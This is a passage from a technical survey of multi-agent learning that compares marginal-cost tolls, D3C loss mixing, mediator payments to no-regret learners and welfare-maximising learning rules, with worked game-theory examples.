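| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.01 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 4 | 268 | 391 | 55.5 | 52 |

These ratios count travel time but not the tolls. Marginal-cost tolls make the worst case worse than having no toll at all.

Marginal-cost tolls can turn a wasteful outcome into an equilibrium. This happens in the three-agent congestion game from earlier sections if we add a second copy of every h. Each agent's efficient choice is then two h's and a g, and its wasteful choice is four h's and a g. If everyone chooses wastefully, each agent has a delay of 9 and could cut it to 8 by switching alone, so without tolls this isn't an equilibrium. With tolls, an agent's delay plus toll is 9 + 4 = 13 if it stays and 8 + 5 = 13 if it switches,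 so no agent gains by switching. The total delay at this equilibrium is 27, against an optimum of 9.

Gradient learners would not stay there. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the agents' probabilities of choosing efficiently, the expected social cost is 27 − 6(p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃), so learners that start with positive probabilities converge to the optimum. The worst-case ratios are therefore of little use for deciding which toll works best for these learners.

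The same example applies to agents that care only about the social cost, because they face the same choices as tolled agents. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) has each agent minimise a mixture of its own cost and the social cost. In congestion and cost-sharing games, the worst-case ratio rises as agents become more altruistic. In simpler games, where identical agents each pick one resource with linear delay, the paper's bound for equilibria without randomisation falls as altruism increases.

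### Mixing losses with D3C

Gemp and colleagues wanted a method that needs no central designer to compute externalities. In D3C, agents learn how much of one another's losses to minimise. The weights form a matrix A with non-negative entries, where each row sums to 1. Agent i controls row i, which divides its own loss among all the agents, and it minimises the losses assigned to it:

fᵢᴬ = A₁ᵢf₁ + A₂ᵢf₂ + … + Aₙᵢfₙ

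Because each row sums to 1, the mixed losses have the same total as the original ones.

Even a little mixing of the agents' losses can help a lot. In the effort game from the second section, with κ = 0.1, suppose each agent passes a share a of its loss to the other. Agent 1 then minimises (1 − a)f₁ + af₂, and gradient learners settle where (x² + κ)² = a/(1 − a).

| Share passed on | Effort of each agent | Original loss of each agent |
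|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 9.95 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 3.23 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 1.90 |

D3C agents start with 99% of the weight on their own losses, so they need some signal that tells them when to share more.

### The local price of anarchy

The price of anarchy would be a natural signal, but computing it requires the worst equilibrium and the optimum of the whole game. Gemp and colleagues restrict the game to the line between the current joint strategy and the one after the next gradient step. The local price of anarchy is the highest social cost at an equilibrium of this restricted game, divided by the lowest social cost on the line. For positive losses with Lipschitz gradients (which change at most in proportion to the change in strategy) and a small enough step Δt, Gemp and colleagues bound it by the largest value over agents of

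1 + Δt · ReLU( d/dt log fᵢ + ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖² / (μ̄ fᵢ) )

where fᵢ now stands for the mixed loss and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The term d/dt log fᵢ is the relative rate at which the agent's loss changes while everyone learns. The other term is the agent's own progress relative to its loss, divided by a constant μ̄ that the user picks. The theorem describes μ̄ as a limit on μ, but the proof uses it as a limit on 1 − μ. As μ̄ grows, this term vanishes and only the growth of the losses matters.

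In the effort game with both agents at 0.9 and no mixing, each loss is 1.909 and rises at a rate of 0.673, a relative rate of 0.352. Each agent's gradient is 1.8, so with μ̄ = 10 the progress term is 3.24/19.09 = 0.170. With Δt = 0.01, the social cost grows by a factor of 1.0042, within the bound of 1.0052. With Δt = 0.1, it grows by a factor of 1.119 and exceeds the bound of 1.052, because the theorem ignores terms of order Δt², which are not negligible at this step size.

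The proof applies the smoothness inequality to the points before and after the step. An agent that undid its own step while the others kept theirs would raise its loss by about Δt‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖². Let bᵢ and cᵢ be its losses before and after the step. It is enough for each agent to satisfy

cᵢ + Δt‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖² ≤ λᵢbᵢ + μᵢcᵢ

The smallest possible λᵢ/(1 − μᵢ) is then cᵢ/bᵢ plus the progress term, unless that sum is below 1. Expanding cᵢ/bᵢ for small Δt gives the formula.

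Smoothness on the line requires the inequality to hold for every pair of points. The proof checks one pair, so it establishes only a necessary condition for smoothness. But the bound also follows more directly. On such a short line, each agent does best by taking its step, so the equilibrium is at the far end. To first order, the local ratio is therefore the factor by which the social cost grows, or 1 if the cost falls. A sum of positive losses can't grow by a larger factor than its fastest-growing part, so the largest relative rise in any agent's loss is an upper bound on the social cost's relative rise.

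### How the weights change

Each agent lowers its own part of the bound by gradient descent on its row of A. In practice, Gemp and colleagues drop the logarithm and replace the progress term with a constant ε, so agent i minimises

ReLU( d/dt fᵢ + ε )

This version accepts negative losses, and adding a constant to every loss no longer affects it. But the agents no longer minimise the theorem's bound. An optional penalty pulls each agent's weights back towards its own loss.

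With ε = 0, an agent keeps its weights while its mixed loss falls and changes them when the loss rises. Gemp and colleagues compare this to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the effort game at 0.9, agent 1's loss rises at a rate of 0.673. Passing a small share a to agent 2 lowers that rate by about 2.16a, because agent 2 then cuts its effort more slowly. Agent 1 therefore shares more. Unlike opponent shaping, which had no effect in this game, D3C changes agent 2's gradient directly.

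Computing d/dt fᵢ requires derivatives of the other agents' losses, which reinforcement learners don't have. In the version for observed rewards, each agent randomly perturbs its weights and trains with them for a short trial. If its average return falls, it moves its weights in the opposite direction; otherwise it leaves them alone. The agents broadcast only their rewards, which takes much less communication than sharing policies. For Coins and Cleanup, though, Gemp and colleagues set ε to 100, so the weights move after nearly every trial, whether or not the return fell. Most of that movement is noise that has to average out over many trials.

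They tested D3C in five games:

| Game | Agents | Runs | Baseline | Result with D3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braess network | 4 | 1,000 | Gradient descent, 1.23 times the optimum | Near the optimum on average |
| Smooth prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 1,000 | Gradient descent, 1.11 times the optimum | The optimum |
| Trust-Your-Brother | 2 | 1,000 | Policy gradient | Median return near the maximum |
| Coins | 2 | 10 | Own-reward, imitating and fully cooperative agents | Near the fully cooperative return |
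| Cleanup | 5 | 10 | Own-reward and fully cooperative agents | Higher total and individual rewards than own-reward agents |

The first two games used exact gradients, and the others used observed rewards. D3C also shortened the average commute in 1,000 randomly generated networks with Braess's paradox. The ten-agent dilemma is a weak test because there was only an 11% gap to close, but D3C also reached the optimum with two agents, where the gap is a factor of 2.

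In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two prey around a table, and the one it corners can escape only if the other moves out of the way. A prey loses 0.01 for moving and 1 for being next to the predator, so the helper loses little but gains nothing. Cooperation was less steady in Coins, where agents under several settings learned to cooperate, defected for a while and then cooperated again. Gemp and colleagues used five extra runs in Coins and Cleanup to choose D3C's settings, but used untuned defaults for the underlying learner.

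In Cleanup, fully cooperative agents, which were trained on the total reward, always split into three that ate apples and two that only cleaned the river. D3C agents took turns instead, and all of them earned some reward.

### A small local ratio can hide a large global one

In the 20-step run of the effort game in the second section, the social cost grew by about 9% per step on average, yet it ended at 5.3 times the optimum. With smaller steps, every local ratio would be closer to 1, but the run would end in the same place, where no agent moves and the local ratio is exactly 1.

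D3C can therefore stop too early. Suppose the agents' efforts in the effort game have fallen to 0.5 by the time each passes on 11% of its loss. Their mixed gradients are then zero, so their losses stay at 3.1 instead of the optimal 1.9. The weights also stop changing if ε = 0, though a positive ε would keep them moving.

Gemp and colleagues report a similar stop in a game with losses x₁² and x₂² − 1.1x₁². The total loss has no minimum, because agent 1 can keep lowering it by increasing its own loss. D3C agents stopped at losses of about 1.08 and −1.16. They present this as a desirable compromise, since minimising the total would make agent 1's loss grow without limit. Still, a local ratio of 1 did not mean that the agents were near a social optimum.

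Full cooperation wouldn't solve the problem of local minima. Agents that weigh all losses equally can still end at the worse of two minima, as in the shared loss from the second section.

Gemp and colleagues prove convergence only under narrow conditions. Strategies must be unconstrained, and each agent's loss must curve upwards in every agent's strategy, by more than the sum of the absolute mixed second derivatives in the same row of that loss's Hessian. For any fixed A, the mixed game then has a unique equilibrium, which gradient descent reaches from every starting point. The smooth prisoner's dilemma meets these conditions, but the effort game does not, because near zero each loss curves downwards in the other agent's effort. The theorem does not cover learning while A changes. The equilibrium is also for the mixed game, not the original one, so agents might still lower their original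 losses by deviating.

### Honest reports and willing agents

D3C assumes that agents report their rewards truthfully and learn from the mixture. In the smooth prisoner's dilemma with two agents, honest equal mixing gives each a loss of c²/2. Suppose agent 1 reports three times its true loss and secretly plays 0. Agent 2 then minimises x₂² + 3(x₂ − c)² and plays 3c/4. Agent 1's loss falls to c²/16, while agent 2's rises to 25c²/16, which is worse than the c² it would get if both defected. An agent can also shift its losses onto others without lying, because they can't refuse losses assigned to them. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that this lets an agent "force a transaction".

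Refusing to take part in D3C can backfire. In the ten-agent prisoner's dilemma with c = 1, each agent's loss is 9 if everyone defects. If five agents join D3C and five defect, each member's loss falls to 8.2 and each defector's rises to 9.8. The defectors do worse because members can withhold cooperation from each of them individually.

That isn't possible when effort benefits everyone. Suppose four agents choose efforts xᵢ, and each has a loss of xᵢ² minus the others' total effort. If all four minimise the total loss, each exerts 1.5 and has a loss of −2.25. If one leaves and the other three minimise their own joint loss, they exert 1 each. The leaver then has a loss of −3 and each of the others has a loss of −1, so every agent would prefer to let the others cooperate without it.

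### Paying learners to reach a better equilibrium

A designer who can pay agents can sometimes rely on less cooperative ones. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches low-regret learners and pays them to reach a chosen pure Nash equilibrium. With payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, an agent that plays its equilibrium action gets a small bonus α, plus 1 if anyone else doesn't play theirs. The equilibrium action then earns the agent at least α more than any other action, whatever the others do. Once everyone complies, the mediator pays each agent only α.

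In the stag hunt from the section on equilibrium selection, dividing the payoffs by 5 gives 1 for hunting stag together, 0.8 for hunting hare against a stag hunter, 0.4 for hunting hare together and 0 for hunting stag alone. Suppose both agents start by hunting hare with certainty, η = 0.1 and α = 0.1. The mediator's payments raise the slope towards stag to 0.7 − 0.4y, where y is the other agent's probability of hunting stag. After 12 steps both probabilities pass 2/3, which puts the learners in the basin of the better equilibrium, so the mediator can stop paying. By then it has paid each agent about 2.6 in total. Once they reach that equilibrium, each agent will earn 0.6 more per round than from hunting hare together.

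Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for *all* low-regret learners. In their counterexample, the learners return to the bad equilibrium whenever the mediator stops making it unattractive, and still have low regret. The total must therefore grow with the number of rounds T, though the average payment can shrink to zero. If each agent's regret grows like √T, then with the right α, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like T^(−1/4). For two agents with a regret of at most √T, their theorem guarantees that both are below 0.1 only after about ten million rounds.

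The larger restriction is that the target must be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect saves a year by confessing, so to keep them silent the mediator would have to compensate each for that year in every round, forever. Steering can reduce the price of anarchy to the price of stability but no further, unless the mediator also gives advice. Advice lets the mediator reach a wider class of correlated equilibria, and it is also necessary for some randomised Nash equilibria. In games with several moves, constant payments per round can fail if the mediator sees only the moves agents actually make.

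### Learning rules designed to maximise welfare

A designer who controls the agents' software can replace gradient descent with another learning rule. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) analyses a known rule that uses only an agent's own actions and payoffs. A content agent repeats its action except for rare experiments. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and tries actions at random. It becomes content again with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is its latest payoff (between 0 and 1) and ε is a small constant.

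Agents settle at an outcome only if each accepts its payoff there. Multiplying their probabilities of accepting gives ε raised to the number of agents minus their total payoff, so they are most likely to settle at the outcome with the highest welfare. As ε tends to zero, they spend almost all their time there in any *interdependent* game, one where every group of agents can affect someone outside it. But they may take a very long time to find it, because with two agents and ε = 0.01, a content agent experiments at most once in 10,000 rounds on average.

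Shah and Marden show how much this depends on everyone following the rule. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and its partner gets 0. Two agents that follow the rule learn to cooperate. If one agent always cooperates instead, the other learns to exploit it, and total welfare falls from 1 to 0.8. If one agent plays at random, the other never settles. A selfish agent can also switch to a different rule that secures it the highest payoff, 0.8.

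Shah and Marden prove that for any rule that always leads its followers to maximise welfare using only their own actions and payoffs, there is a game in which an agent has a reason to deviate. The agent follows the rule but feeds it distorted payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it replaces 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. Apparent welfare is now 0.9 when it defects alone and only 0.52 when both cooperate, so the rule leads it to defect and the other agent to cooperate. Exaggerating one's losses in D3C works the same way. The theorem doesn't cover agents that communicate, and Shah and Marden suggest that communication may be needed to detect a deviant. However, D3C shows that communication alone isn't enough.

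The methods place different demands on a designer:

| Method | What the designer must know | What the designer must be able to do | What the method aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost tolls | How delays rise with load, and how agents weigh tolls | Measure the load on each resource and charge its users | The social optimum |
| D3C | No model of the game, but suitable learning rates and ε | Make agents share true rewards and learn from the mixture | A point where mixed losses stop rising |
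| Steering payments | The payoffs, a target equilibrium and a limit on regret | Observe play and pay agents | The best equilibrium |
| Welfare-maximising rule | The number of agents and the range of payoffs | Install the same rule in every agent | The social optimum, in the very long run |
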